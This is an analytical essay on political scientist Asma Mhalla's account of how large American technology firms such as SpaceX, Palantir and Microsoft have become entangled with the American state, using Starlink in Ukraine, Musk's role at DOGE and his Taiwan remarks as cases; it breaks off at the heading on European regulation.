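# Asma Mhalla on the fusion of Big Tech and the American state

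## Who Asma Mhalla is and what she means by BigTech and BigState

Asma Mhalla is a French-Tunisian political scientist who writes about the political power of technology companies. She argues that the largest American technology companies and the American state have become so entangled that they now work as a hybrid power. The state depends on the companies' satellites, software and data, and the companies depend on the state's money, contracts and law. Mhalla calls the companies "BigTech" and the state "BigState". Her French publisher prints each term as one word, while translators usually split them into "Big Tech" and "Big State".

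### Career and publications

Mhalla holds a doctorate in political studies and is a researcher at the Laboratoire d'Anthropologie Politique, a laboratory of two French public research institutions, the EHESS and the CNRS, according to Seuil's press release for *Technopolitique* (2024). Seuil adds that she teaches at Sciences Po and the École Polytechnique and advises public institutions on technology policy. Polytechnique Insights, the École Polytechnique's online magazine, also lists Columbia University's Global Centers among her teaching posts. In the summer of 2023 she produced and presented the series *CyberPouvoirs* on the public radio station France Inter. Mhalla's own profile lists her as a Visiting Fellow at New York University in 2026, and she now writes the newsletter *Dangerous Ideas*.

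Mhalla was already using much of her vocabulary in 2022, when she wrote two articles for *Le Grand Continent*, a European journal of politics and strategy. The first, published on 29 June, dealt with the technopolitics of social networks. In the second, published on 18 October, before Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, she tried to reconstruct a political doctrine from his most controversial tweets. The Latin American journal *Nueva Sociedad* printed a Spanish translation of the second article at the end of that year. This text, *Musk 3t* (2022), is the first in which Mhalla explains at any length how she sees the relationship between a technology company and its home state.

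Her first book on the subject, *Technopolitique*, followed on 23 February 2024, with a subtitle that translates as "how technology makes soldiers of us". Points published the paperback in 2025, and Chiara Bongiovanni translated the book into Italian. In *Cyberpunk*, published by Seuil in September 2025, Mhalla argues that a new, technological form of totalitarianism is taking root in the United States. Seven Stories Press, which publishes Simon Pare's English translation of *Cyberpunk*, puts the book's French sales at more than 50,000 copies.

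Neither book is an academic monograph. Erika Pirić (2025), reviewing *Cyberpunk* for a Croatian political science journal, calls it a polemical book in a journalistic style, removed from formal scholarship. In the introduction to its predecessor, *Tecnopolitica*, Mhalla offers Italian readers a "necessarily subjective" political vision and says she does not intend to write a specialist's technical study. The definitions in that introduction are accordingly short, about a sentence each. They indicate the general subject of each term but leave considerable room for interpretation about what it covers.

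### BigTech, technopolitics and Total Technology

In ordinary usage "Big Tech" means a handful of very large American firms, usually Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, which the French press calls by their initials, GAFAM. Mhalla puts more emphasis on firms that work for governments. In the Musk article she names Microsoft, Palantir and Google alongside Musk's own companies as participants in shaping the American role in the world. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, and SpaceX launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network. She includes them because of their government work, although neither is a consumer giant.

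Mhalla considers such a company BigTech because it is hybrid. It remains a business, but it now also acts in politics, diplomacy and war, which are areas of state sovereignty, and it is becoming one of the "key suppliers to the functioning of the state apparatus". She makes this argument in *The proper uses of technology*, an interview she gave to the French foreign affairs review Politique Internationale during the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. By hybrid she does not mean that technology firms have spread into health, media, telecommunications and industry, since many large firms expand from one market into others. Her examples are mostly individuals, such as Musk, whose statements the media and others receive as they would a ruler's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who toured the world in 2023 to promote ChatGPT in a manner she describes as diplomatic.

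Mhalla puts it more briefly in the book's introduction, where she calls Big Tech "new structures of power" that impose themselves as the alter ego of the Big States. "Alter ego" suggests that Big Tech is closer to the state than a rival would be, but less obedient than a servant. She also describes the current age as one of symbiosis, an organic fusion in which different entities integrate, survive and evolve together. She insists that symbiosis goes further than overlap and is more dangerous.

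Mhalla proposes a field she calls technopolitics to study objects of this kind. English-speaking writers began using the word around 2010 to describe how citizens used digital tools, above all social networks, to mobilise politically, as when protesters organise on Facebook. Mhalla instead uses it for the study of large political and ideological systems, which draws on economics, law, philosophy, international relations and history as well as technology. She writes that this work includes criticism of technology, which should not be confused with technophobia.

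She does not always keep to this definition. In the Musk article, technopolitics is the third "t" of a doctrine she calls Musk-3t, after economic trolling and total technology. There the word refers to something Musk does, not a discipline that studies him. A section heading in the book likewise refers to a technopolitics that mirrors the American Big State. The two senses cause little confusion, since "politics" in English also means both an activity and the study of it, but a reader has to notice which one she means.

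Mhalla's most ambitious term is Total Technology. In the introduction, she defines it as the idea that technology carries a total political and ideological project because of its will to power and to unlimited control. Taken literally, this is hard to accept because technologies have no will, and it is fair to ask whose project it is.

Mhalla's 2022 article gives a clearer answer because it attributes the project of total technology to one person, Musk. She traces his conception to a libertarian ideology that treats technology as the solution to every problem. Her first piece of evidence is Starlink, which Musk proposed as a remedy for problems as different as the war in Ukraine, deforestation in the Amazon and hunger in Africa. She compares the satellites to a panopticon, a prison designed so that one guard can watch every inmate, extended to the whole planet. Her second piece of evidence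 is Musk's plan to turn Twitter into an "everything app" like the Chinese service WeChat, a closed system that connects all of a person's digital services and lets the operator capture data continuously. In 2022, "total" therefore has a fairly definite meaning: one operator runs a closed system that covers every use. By 2024 Mhalla attributes the project to technology in general, which makes the claim broader and harder to check. It is easier to assess if one asks which company wants control of what.

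### What "BigState" refers to

Mhalla defines Big States most plainly in the same Politique Internationale interview, as states that "not only work closely with Big Tech" but above all make massive use of technological tools to shape their power policies. She adds that the American and Chinese models are very similar in this respect.

By her definition, then, BigState is a type of state, and the United States is one example. A BigState can evidently be a democracy, though she thinks that cheap mass surveillance will tempt it. Mhalla distinguishes what she calls the techno-authoritarian states, Russia, China and in some respects India, which push surveillance to its limit, from countries such as France, where safeguards survive. It is less clear what qualifies a state as a BigState. She notes that governments regularly award Big Tech large contracts in transport, health and digital services,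 and that some projects, such as Microsoft's in the United Kingdom, become almost programmes of national importance. Britain seems to meet the condition of cooperation, but she does not say whether that makes it a BigState.

It is also unclear whether the companies stand outside the BigState or form part of it. Two section headings in *Technopolitique* imply that they are separate. One is "Big Tech versus Big State", and the other refers to a functional continuum between the two, Mhalla's phrase for the idea that company and state perform linked parts of the same functions. But a third heading, "Big Tech at the heart of the Big State", in the chapter on an American techno-military complex, suggests that the companies are inside the state. The headings cannot settle the question, since an author may choose headings for effect.

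When Mhalla calls Big Tech the alter ego of the Big States, she has to mean the states alone, since a company can hardly be the alter ego of something that already includes it. The definition in the interview also applies to states, and she uses other words for the combination, such as symbiosis and continuum. But the distinction is hard to maintain, because by her definition a state counts as a Big State partly because it works with Big Tech. If companies supply what the state apparatus needs to function, SpaceX could be described either as a supplier to the BigState or as part of it, and Mhalla leaves that open. It is safest to read "BigState" as her word for the state, by which she means a state already changed by its partners.

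In its press release for *Technopolitique*, Mhalla's publisher, Seuil, writes that the ambivalent ties between BigTech and "BigState" have produced a new two-headed Leviathan with a desire for power beyond limits. Mhalla refers to "the new Leviathan" in a section heading, but the two-headed image comes from Seuil.

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes named the state after a sea monster in the Hebrew Bible. Hobbes argued that life without a common authority would be a war of everyone against everyone. To escape it, people agree with one another to give up their right to govern themselves and to authorise a sovereign, either one person or an assembly, to act for them all. The engraving at the front of the book shows the result as a crowned giant whose body is made up of hundreds of small human figures. The giant's single head is essential to Hobbes's argument, because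 he held that a divided sovereign power destroys itself and brings back the war it was meant to end. He compared a government of several independent powers to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side.

A Leviathan with two heads is therefore a contradiction in Hobbes's terms, which presumably made the phrase appealing for a press release. It means that a single body of power now has two centres of direction, only one of which the public authorised. It leaves unclear which one decides when they disagree.

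Mhalla returned to the two-headed image in *Cyberpunk, le nouveau système totalitaire* (2025), but the heads were now two men instead of institutions. According to the summary in a French defence library's catalogue, the book concerns a technopolitical creature that arose from the chaotic alliance of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, in which one head runs the show and the other codes the system. This version is more vivid but also more fragile, since Musk had already left the administration when the book appeared in September.

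In its description, Seven Stories Press, Mhalla's American publisher, credits her with developing the concept of the "BigState" across both books and says she argues in *Cyberpunk* that Big Tech constitutes "a parallel sovereignty". In 2022 she had written nearly the opposite. She considered it a common error to see the companies as "parallel states", and argued that American sovereignty was being reconfigured, not diluted. The second Trump administration may have changed her mind, but publicity copy is poor evidence of that, and her own earlier, more careful wording deserves more trust where the two conflict.

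### Capability and authority

The disagreement over parallel states rests on a distinction that French makes easily and English does not. *Puissance* is power as capability, the strength to do something, as in a military power or the power of an engine. *Pouvoir* is power as authority, the standing to make decisions that bind others, and in everyday French *le pouvoir* can mean the government. In Italian, the title of the sixth chapter of Mhalla's *Technopolitique* is "Potenza non è (sempre) potere", or roughly "capability is not (always) authority". Other translations often lose the distinction. The Spanish version of the Musk article uses *poder* for both words, and Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics conference, resorted to "power and might" in its English summary of her research.

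Mhalla made essentially the same distinction before the book, in *Musk 3t*, where she writes that techno-industrial power is not exactly the same as institutional and political power. SpaceX has rockets and satellites that the American government wants, and Musk uses them to serve American foreign policy. But the government has the final say, which it can exercise through money, in the form of subsidies, purchase orders and taxes, or through the law. She describes the companies as technological auxiliaries, some of them very strong. Her example is Starlink's arrival in Ukraine in 2022, when SpaceX provided the connection at the Ukrainian government's request and with the American government's approval.

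Another case in the same article fits her argument less well. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock markets, fined Musk for false and misleading statements after he tweeted about taking Tesla off the stock exchange. It also required Tesla's lawyers to check his tweets about the company before publication. Musk paid a fine that was trivial relative to his fortune and stayed in his post, and by Mhalla's account nobody checked the tweets any more than before. If BigTech typically has capability without authority, the state here had the reverse, because it had legal authority but could not enforce it against a man who can move a market with a sentence. This weakens her confidence that the government has the last word.

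Mhalla's view of sovereignty explains why the distinction matters to her. In an early interview, Souveraine Tech's *L'État n'est plus stratège depuis longtemps mais fait du management de programme*, she defines sovereignty as a people's capacity to determine its own affairs under given rules and a given political architecture, such as representative democracy, rather than as supreme power. Those who govern hold power by temporary delegation and owe transparency and responsibility in return. Authority in this sense comes with a mandate, whereas a company like SpaceX can have capability without being elected.

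A state can remain sovereign while depending on private firms, Mhalla told Souveraine Tech. Governments short of money and technical skill contract work out, and so depend on whichever firms master the technology best, including French ones. She gave the example of the French government's decision to host the nation's health data with Microsoft, which she said officials made because they wanted the best ready-made offer on the market. She called France "dependent, certainly, but sovereign", because it could legally end such an arrangement tomorrow if it was willing to accept the consequences.

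## How the companies and the American state come to depend on each other

France has the legal right to drop Microsoft tomorrow, but using it would be hard because a state that has contracted out its technical work for years has few people left who could take it back. Mhalla explained how this happens in the same interview. Souveraine Tech asked her whether states were turning into platforms or platforms were acquiring the powers of states. She preferred to describe a hybrid entanglement that varies from case to case, and called it a functional continuum.

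Dependence begins when the state buys technology. Mhalla says the French state stopped being a strategist long ago and now manages programmes. It therefore buys what works straight away, as officials did when they chose Microsoft for the health data, and American firms have the advantage there. A state that keeps buying this way never builds an industry of its own, so the American offer is likely to be better again at the next tender. The supplier is less dependent, because a large technology firm can treat the state as one market among many and serve it if the returns are good. By the time of the interview, the French authorities had promised to take the health data away from Microsoft, and Mhalla thought the country had already entered a phase of "damage control".

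The same kind of purchase that makes France dependent on a foreign company ties the American state to a domestic one, with which it shares a rival, China. Mhalla argues that Washington is trying to consolidate a leadership that China has badly shaken, and that GAFAM serve as the "armed wings" of the United States in the race for data and artificial intelligence. Seuil likewise describes the companies as central to building American power against China. This rivalry would strengthen the tie between the state and the companies, since a government that regards its largest firms as weapons has little reason to make them smaller.

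Rivalry with China affects companies differently, though. Tesla needs Chinese customers, and in 2022 Mhalla suggested, only as a hypothesis, that Beijing could exploit Musk's dependence on them in its technology war with Washington. If this is even partly right, China has leverage over a man whose satellites serve American foreign policy.

### A continuum instead of parallel states

Mhalla objects to the phrase "parallel states" because she places the company and its home state on this continuum, where each performs part of a larger task. SpaceX launches and operates the satellites, and the American government approves their use in a foreign war. People who use the phrase imagine two separate powers, so that whatever the company gains, the government loses. In Mhalla's account, both can grow stronger at once, and American sovereignty can change form without weakening.

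Mhalla's claim that the state keeps the last word is separate from her claim that the companies and the state form a continuum. Both claims imply that the companies have not escaped the state, but a continuum only requires that the two be connected, whichever of them commands when they want different things.

Mhalla's argument that the state has the last word rests mostly on its formal powers, which are law and money. How much these help depends on which side can hold out longer. A threat to cancel a contract works if the government can buy the same service elsewhere, and in a market this concentrated it often cannot. Mhalla acknowledges the problem in the same article, where she warns against "toxic" codependence on a gatekeeper whom the state would like to be rid of. She also limits her confidence to the present, writing that for now Musk is not fundamentally obstructing American interests,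 "but tomorrow?"

### What each side supplies

The exchange is most visible in defence. The companies supply satellites, software and artificial intelligence that armies now use in combat. In Politique Internationale, Mhalla gives examples from Ukraine and Gaza, where she thinks the new tools, above all drones, support older ways of fighting without replacing them. She also mentions the software that Israel uses for "surgical strikes", a notion she doubts. In return, the state buys the companies' products and, in wartime, gives them access to the enormous amount of data a battlefield produces. The Spectator Australia's *How Silicon Valley is calling the shots on the battlefields of Ukraine* (2026) describes a recent case. In January 2026 Palantir and Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom, which gives developers data that no company could have collected in peacetime. They use live data on Shahed-type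 attack drones to train the software of autonomous interceptors.

In a chapter title in *Technopolitique*, Mhalla asks whether the United States is moving towards a "techno-military complex", echoing the military-industrial complex that President Eisenhower warned against in 1961. The parallel is imperfect, because an arms maker traditionally builds what a ministry orders. Palantir did not develop its platforms to fulfil a military tender, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, points out, and its business model puts speed, flexibility and investors' returns ahead of the state's security needs. An army that buys such a product gets it sooner, but has had less say in what the product does.

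In policing and intelligence, the companies supply data and the tools to search it. Mhalla told Souveraine Tech that people first get used to new technologies at home, where they are convenient, and that political and police uses follow. Mass surveillance has become cheap partly because a government need not build the whole system if its citizens have already bought much of it. She expects a downside for the state, because police officers and judges who rely on predictive software come to feel less responsible for the result, and a citizen has nobody to negotiate with when the software makes a mistake.

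American intelligence agencies took this route some time ago. According to Cahiers français' *Les conséquences démocratiques des mutations de la surveillance numérique* (2024), their surveillance programmes drew on the data of the large internet platforms and on telephone companies, and grew up largely outside the law, although American law had favoured intelligence work since September 2001. In 2024 Congress extended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the agencies can compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. "Codependence" fits less well here, because the state compels the companies more than it pays them. The agencies plainly need the platforms' data, but it is harder to say what the platforms need from the agencies. "Continuum" still fits, and Mhalla evidently means it to, since she puts the section of *Technopolitique*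 of that name in her chapter on "total information", among sections on surveillance.

Dependence on infrastructure is harder to undo because so many other services run on it. Mhalla's example is Starlink, but the cloud, meaning storage and computing that a company rents out from its own data centres, is an equally good one. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Amazon and Microsoft helped to move Ukrainian government data to data centres elsewhere in Europe. Amazon alone backed up more than ten petabytes from 27 ministries and 18 universities, by The Spectator Australia's count. Tobias Liebetrau, who studied the episode with Jeppe T. Jacobsen, points out in the University of Copenhagen's *Digital infrastructure reshapes the logic of war* that governments contributed too. Because the data was now in NATO countries, Russia could not bomb it without attacking the alliance, a kind of protection no company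 can sell. Ukraine, in turn, could keep the core functions of its state going only through private infrastructure.

Mhalla treats data as a source of power in its own right, though it is also partly a by-product of all this. Companies collect it for commercial reasons, and whoever has access can then study individuals almost as an entomologist studies insects. Governments, she adds, can be examined in the same way. States supply public records, such as the French health data, and the legal order in which the company works. American law applies to American companies abroad, so a European government that stores its records with one of them depends on the company for the service and is also exposed to the American state, which can benefit without being a party to the contract.

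Companies also learn things about a state's security that the state does not know. The day before Russia invaded Ukraine, Microsoft's analysts detected FoxBlade, a program designed to wipe Ukrainian computers, and warned the Ukrainian and American governments. Intelligence services and European institutions now cite Microsoft's reports on Russian cyberattacks. Liebetrau concludes that the company helps define the threat, and that allied states may have to compete for its attention in a crisis.

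### Starlink in Ukraine

Mhalla examines one case of this dependence in detail, the use of Starlink in Ukraine. Hours before Russia invaded in February 2022, Russian military hackers disabled around 45,000 modems on the Viasat satellite network and crippled the Ukrainian army's communications. Two days into the war, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, appealed to Musk on Twitter for Starlink stations. Musk replied within hours that the service was active, and the first terminals arrived two days later. Washington gave its approval. Mhalla explains that the Ukrainian army needed a backup connection for logistics and for coordinating troops that would keep working where Russia had attacked the network.

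On 14 October 2022 CNN reported on a letter in which SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for the Starlink service itself. SpaceX put the cost at about $20 million a month and asked the Pentagon to cover the next twelve months, about $240 million at that rate. Musk attributed part of the cost to defending the network against Russian attempts to "kill Starlink".

Mhalla published her article four days later. She set aside the argument over who had paid how much and drew three lessons. The first was that Musk had gained a hold over part of the Pentagon's chain of services, so the Pentagon depended on him to some degree while he needed its money. She calls this codependence. The second was that the affair confirmed Big Tech's fully geopolitical role. The third was that, since civilians and armies use the same satellites, somebody has to work out how to govern and control the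 military use.

"Siege" implies a plan, and there is little evidence of one. SpaceX may simply have given away a service and found it expensive. Either way, the Pentagon was in much the same position. In February, Washington could have withheld its approval with little harm to itself. By October, Ukrainian units were fighting with the terminals, and an interruption would have hurt an ally in the middle of a war, so Washington still had the money but could not bargain hard over it.

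Musk dropped the request within days, and in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine under contract. The Spectator Australia reports that more than 200,000 terminals are thought to be operating in Ukraine, and that donors, including the European Union and the American and Polish governments, have funded about 80 per cent of them.

Paying for the terminals has not given the donors control over them. In September 2022, Ukrainian naval drones set out to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Musk refused to extend coverage there, arguing that SpaceX would become complicit in a major act of war. The University of Copenhagen says he switched off existing coverage, which would be more serious. Reuters later reported that Musk also ordered an engineer to cut off at least 100 terminals near Beryslav during Ukraine's counter-offensive in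 Kherson that autumn. A Ukrainian military source said the outage caused an encirclement to fail. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts it disputed.

Mhalla's article mentions neither episode, and both seem to conflict with her view that the government has the last word. Liebetrau cites Crimea as an example of a chief executive making a geostrategic decision without government control. But neither account describes Musk refusing an order from Washington, so the episodes do not show that the government has lost the power to give him one.

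The terminals that Russian troops were using are a better test, because in this case Washington did ask SpaceX to act. SpaceX does not let Russian users open accounts, so the Russian army had obtained its terminals on the black market. The Biden administration pressed SpaceX to deactivate them as early as the summer of 2024. Musk acted only in February 2026, after another public appeal from Fedorov, by then defence minister. On 4 February hundreds of terminals in Russian-occupied Ukraine lost their connection. SpaceX now turns off every terminal in Ukraine that is not on a whitelist drawn up by Kyiv. It also disables any terminal moving at 70 to 90 kilometres an hour, so that Russia cannot mount them on heavy drones. The Ukrainian General Staff counted 56 Russian assaults on 5 February, against 80 to 110 on earlier days. One day's count proves little, but Russian military bloggers also complained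 that commanders could no longer control their units.

The Ukrainian government decides which terminals may connect, SpaceX carries out the decision, and donors have paid for most of the equipment. This is almost exactly a functional continuum, except that it includes a foreign ally. It is less clear who has the final say. An American request went unmet for about a year and a half, across a change of president, although the government had contracts and laws it could have used. Perhaps it could not make SpaceX act, or perhaps it did not care enough to try. Only the first explanation would refute Mhalla, and the episode does not rule out the second. *Silicon Valley and War* (2026), an article in the French foreign-policy journal *Politique étrangère*, takes a more worried view than Mhalla did. It describes technology companies as decisive actors in their own right and asks how much autonomy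 states have left in making decisions.

### After Musk joined the government

In 2022 Mhalla could still describe the government and its supplier as two parties to a bargain. But in January 2025 Trump gave Musk a leading role in the new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which began cutting federal spending and staff. Musk still controlled SpaceX, a major federal contractor. Pirić presents the businessman's move into the executive branch as part of the setting for *Cyberpunk*.

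Sautter and Cadou (2025), in *Cyberpunk et si beau livre*, say the central thesis of Mhalla's *Cyberpunk* is that the alliance of BigTech and BigState is emptying democracy of its substance. This suggests that democracy's outward forms stay in place, and Seven Stories Press similarly describes a possible passage to a post-liberal order "without formal rupture". According to the publisher, control over society now works mainly through infrastructure such as platforms, AI systems and the cloud, rather than through censorship or repression. The state had been buying largely the same things from the companies all along. In the book, Mhalla is more concerned with what the state and the companies can do to citizens together than with which of them depends on the other.

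Mhalla compares the alliance with the America of William McKinley, president from 1897 to 1901, whom Trump admires. She likens today's technology giants to the industrial monopolies of that time, and finds the same enthusiasm for tariffs and the same tension between protecting the home market and expanding abroad. Morgan, Carnegie and Rockefeller worked with the government to enrich themselves and extend American power. In Sautter and Cadou's account, Mhalla thinks the present alliance does the same, but that its use of technology to sabotage the democratic values in its way is new.

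The comparison with McKinley's time supports her argument less than it might seem. In 1911, ten years after McKinley's death, the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Rockefeller's Standard Oil under a law passed in 1890. The state had been close to the monopolies, but it could still break them up once a later government chose to. If the parallel holds, the present alliance may be reversible too. Mhalla would presumably reply that Standard Oil did not run the channels through which voters learned about it. That is a fair reply, but it means her argument depends more on the differences from McKinley's time than on the similarities.

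It is also unclear at first what kind of state the companies are allied with. Pirić notes a contradiction in the American project as Mhalla describes it: its leaders insist on an all-powerful nation state while weakening it through privatisation and deregulation. The Leipziger Zeitung's review of the German edition treats DOGE as evidence that corporations have hijacked the state and are gutting it. But the review also quotes Mhalla's more careful description of the "Dileviathan", her name for a two-headed Leviathan, which embodies the "fusion of the disintegrated and reconstituted state and the mega-corporations". In this description the state survives, though it may well have a weaker civil service and a stronger president. Another passage, which C.H. Beck uses to advertise the German edition, describes the new system as at once "state and private".

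*Cyberpunk* therefore leaves the functional continuum in place and if anything strengthens it, since a company's owner working inside the executive brings the two about as close as they can come. But it undercuts the reasoning behind the claim that the state has the last word. Money and law, the levers Mhalla listed in 2022, restrain a supplier only if the people who control them are independent of it. At DOGE, Musk had influence over federal spending while his own company depended partly on federal contracts. The state was still formally in charge, because Musk served at the president's pleasure and was gone within months. Mhalla does not seem to think that the two have merged completely, either. Sautter and Cadou report her as saying that it would be unwise to wait for BigTech and BigState to tear each other apart, which implies that they are still separate enough to fight.

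The bigger change is in how much the state's final say protects everyone else. In 2022 it was reassuring that the state could overrule Musk, because the state, unlike SpaceX, answers to voters. If the people running the government share the companies' aims, citizens will be no better protected when the state has the final say.

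## Platforms as geopolitical actors and how to hold them to account

If citizens cannot count on the state to restrain a company like SpaceX, they need another way to hold it to account, and what would work depends on the kind of power the company has. In 2022 Mhalla wrote that Musk was building a formal geopolitical power that complements the prerogatives of the United States. On this view, a company becomes a geopolitical actor when it can change what governments can do abroad and governments start to deal with it on that basis. Wealth alone is not enough, since a supermarket chain can take in more money than a small country and still have no influence over a war.

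### Money, users and firepower

In the second chapter of *Technopolitique*, Mhalla describes what she calls the triptych of Big Tech. According to her headings, its parts are (1) financial power and power over users, (2) diplomatic power, and (3) the "firepower" of technology.

Musk's purchase of Twitter shows how money can turn into power over users. He agreed to buy the company in the spring of 2022, then announced he was suspending the purchase because he disputed its count of fake accounts. Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, explained the count at length, and Musk replied with a poop emoji. Neither side could prove its figure. Mhalla calls this a "post-truth economy", in which a number becomes an opinion like any other. She adds that American politicians openly asked whether the SEC was still up to its job if tweets could move the market. Musk completed the purchase in October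 2022 for $44 billion.

Buying Twitter, which he renamed X, let Elon Musk decide who could speak there. In an article for the Harvard Kennedy School, Lex Zard recounts that a stalker used an account that tracked Musk's plane to follow a car carrying Musk's son. Musk, who had promised free speech, suspended the account and then suspended journalists who reported on the apparent hypocrisy. X suspended more than 5 million accounts in 2023, 3 million more than in the year before, but much of that total may be spam. The journalists' suspensions are better evidence of Musk's power over speech on the platform, because he made a rule and applied it in a dispute to which he was a party.

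Technological force is easiest to see in war. *Corporate Geopolitics* (Csernatoni, 2025) notes that Palantir supplies Western armies with targeting software. SpaceX can decide which units on a battlefield have a Starlink connection. "Firepower" is a loose word for this, since the armies still do the shooting. The companies have power because they can make an army more effective, or less effective by withdrawing their services.

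### The Taiwan proposal

Mhalla's main example of diplomatic power in 2022 was a remark by Musk about Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. In early October he told the Financial Times that he would recommend "a special administrative zone for Taiwan that is reasonably palatable", according to World Politics Review's *Elon Musk Just Bought $44 Billion of Scrutiny in the U.S.—and China*. Beijing would control the zone. Taipei attacked the idea, rightly in Mhalla's view, while China's ambassador in Washington, Qin Gang, publicly thanked Musk for it (Taipei Times, 2022). Mhalla writes that three days after the interview, China rewarded him with tax credits that made it easier for Chinese customers to buy Teslas.

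Musk annoyed Taipei again a year later with further comments on China. *Taiwan hits out at Elon Musk over his China comments* (Taylor, 2023) reports Taipei's reply that Taiwan is "certainly not for sale". Governments do not usually respond to businessmen's opinions about borders, so the responses from two governments are reasonable evidence that Musk had acquired some diplomatic standing, whatever he meant by the remark.

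What Musk meant is harder to establish. The simplest explanation is that he wanted to sell cars. Mhalla accepts that this may be right, but thinks it leaves out the rest of his business and, with it, the United States. She suggests that Washington keeps a small foothold in China through Musk, and that a private citizen's statement does it little harm. Beijing might even allow his planned "everything app" into part of its market. That would weaken Chinese technology firms that the Communist Party distrusts and make Musk, who already relies on Tesla's sales in China, more dependent on the country. Mhalla presents all this as hypothesis, and says the future will tell whether Musk is a man without law or a Trojan horse.

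Mhalla is right to be cautious. The timing of the tax credits is weak evidence, and if the same remark can serve both Washington and Beijing, it is hard for any later event to contradict her reading. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, said in the Taipei Times that Musk was becoming a mouthpiece for governments that act against American interests, which fits poorly with Mhalla's picture of a technological auxiliary. Her most modest claim, that Musk could be open to coercion from China, holds up best because it does not depend on knowing what he intended. *After Elon Musk's Takeover of Twitter, It's the EU's Move* (Muñoz, 2022) gave the same warning about Twitter's new owner.

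### What a company lacks as a sovereign

Musk's companies set rules for speech, deal with governments and control access to a network, as states do, and Csernatoni accordingly writes of "corporate sovereigns". But the companies lack most of what makes a state sovereign, including territory, police, the power to tax and a mandate from voters, and they operate under laws made by states. Musk promised that Twitter would follow local law wherever it operated. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Elon Musk Has Inherited Twitter's India Problem* (2022), Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School saw a "deep tension" in this promise, because authoritarian governments, which write some of those laws, are the biggest threat to free speech.

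Mhalla made a similar point about Europe soon after the purchase. In the Green European Journal's *What Is Europe's Place in the US-China Technology Race?*, she found it amusing that Europeans were importing an American panic. Americans had reason to worry, because the First Amendment protects a platform's own choices about what to publish. In Europe, however, Twitter would have to obey the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, as well as national laws such as the French press law of 1881. Nobody can ban a state from its own territory, but under the DSA the Union can ban a platform or fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to the German foreign-policy institute DGAP.

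### One company in three roles

Mhalla ends the 2022 article with the problem of hybrid actors, which are at once private companies, geopolitical actors and sometimes public spaces. When Musk spoke about Taiwan, he ran a carmaker with Chinese customers and a satellite company that the Pentagon needed, and he was about to own a leading forum for political debate. A different authority deals with each role. The SEC asks whether he has misled investors, the Pentagon whether the satellites work, and European regulators whether the platform removes illegal content. Nobody is responsible for asking whether one person should hold all three positions, none of which voters have authorised. This division of oversight is a fair example of the regulation Mhalla described to Politique Internationale as often "too siloed".

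By January 2025 Musk was using X to support far-right parties in Europe. In *Taking the Pulse*, Momtaz (2025) asked Mhalla and other specialists whether this was meddling. Mhalla replied that Musk had committed no crime, but that what is legal is not always legitimate. She wondered whether he was acting as a proxy for the new American administration, and observed that Trump had never publicly disavowed him. This ambiguity is useful to a government, because when a businessman campaigns for a foreign party, it is unclear whom that party's country should complain to. If an ambassador did the same, the host country could expel him and complain to the state that sent him.

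In 2022, Mhalla listed four matters to settle. The first was who controls the internal governance of companies that are critical to the general interest. She called for a clear division of roles between states and companies, and for new or redesigned oversight institutions, because she considered most existing ones obsolete. The second was dual-use technology, where she wanted to separate military from civilian uses, with different rules on control and confidentiality and with funding that outsiders can trace. She saw the dispute over who was paying for Starlink in Ukraine as a symptom of this problem.

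The state also needs several suppliers, so that it has an alternative if one fails. Mhalla includes personal as well as industrial failure, which is sensible when so much depends on one man's temper. Finally, she asked what responsibility opinion leaders bear for public statements that poison debate or cause diplomatic problems. China would have made Musk disappear for a few weeks, she remarked, as it did Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba; a democracy cannot do that. A British member of parliament had proposed financial sanctions against Musk, but Mhalla doubted that they would be a lasting solution. She offers no other, and this is the weakest of the four points, since any rule strong enough to stop Musk from talking about Taiwan would also keep many people with better ideas from speaking.

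### Co-governance

The last chapter of *Technopolitique* opens with co-governance, which Mhalla's heading links to an "enlarged", solidarity-based sovereignty. The 2022 article already used the term, but only for Big Tech's strictly military activities, which public authorities and companies would govern together. Mhalla had proposed something comparable for France in her interview with Souveraine Tech. Under a "mixed" model, the state would work with Big Tech on public-interest projects and acquire technology and skills from the companies, somewhat as China did, with a plan for the next 20 or 30 years. It would keep strategic assets and the core functions of government for itself.

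Governments and companies would have to act, and the government's main power would be its contracts. Mhalla does not say in either text who decides when the partners disagree, or what penalty a company faces if it breaks its commitments. Csernatoni is more specific about expectations, proposing structured partnerships that make clear before a crisis what governments expect when a company provides or withdraws a critical service. Such an agreement would have established in advance whether Musk had the right to refuse to cover Sevastopol.

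An agreement would still leave the state dependent on its supplier. Crespi, Guarascio and Reljic argue that the mutual dependence of Big Tech and the military strengthens the companies economically and weakens the state's capacity. If they are right, co-governance with a single supplier will become less equal the longer it lasts. Washington's 2026 quarrel with the AI company Anthropic suggests such dependence, since the administration banned the company but, according to Atlantico's *Néo-féodalisme planétaire* (2026), secretly kept using it. Mhalla's best answer is the diversity of suppliers she called for in 2022. This probably has to come before any agreement, because a government without a second satellite network can only ask SpaceX to honor it.

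Co-governance may also formalise the fusion it is supposed to restrain. Mhalla evidently means it as a constraint, since she pairs it with the separation of uses and with traceable money. But if Washington had signed a co-governance agreement with SpaceX while Musk was at DOGE, he would have had influence over both parties. Such an agreement protects citizens only if an outside body, such as a court, a parliament or an independent auditor, can see the terms and enforce them. Mhalla's demand for accountability suggests a need for this kind of oversight, but she does not say who should provide it.

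### Regulation from Europe

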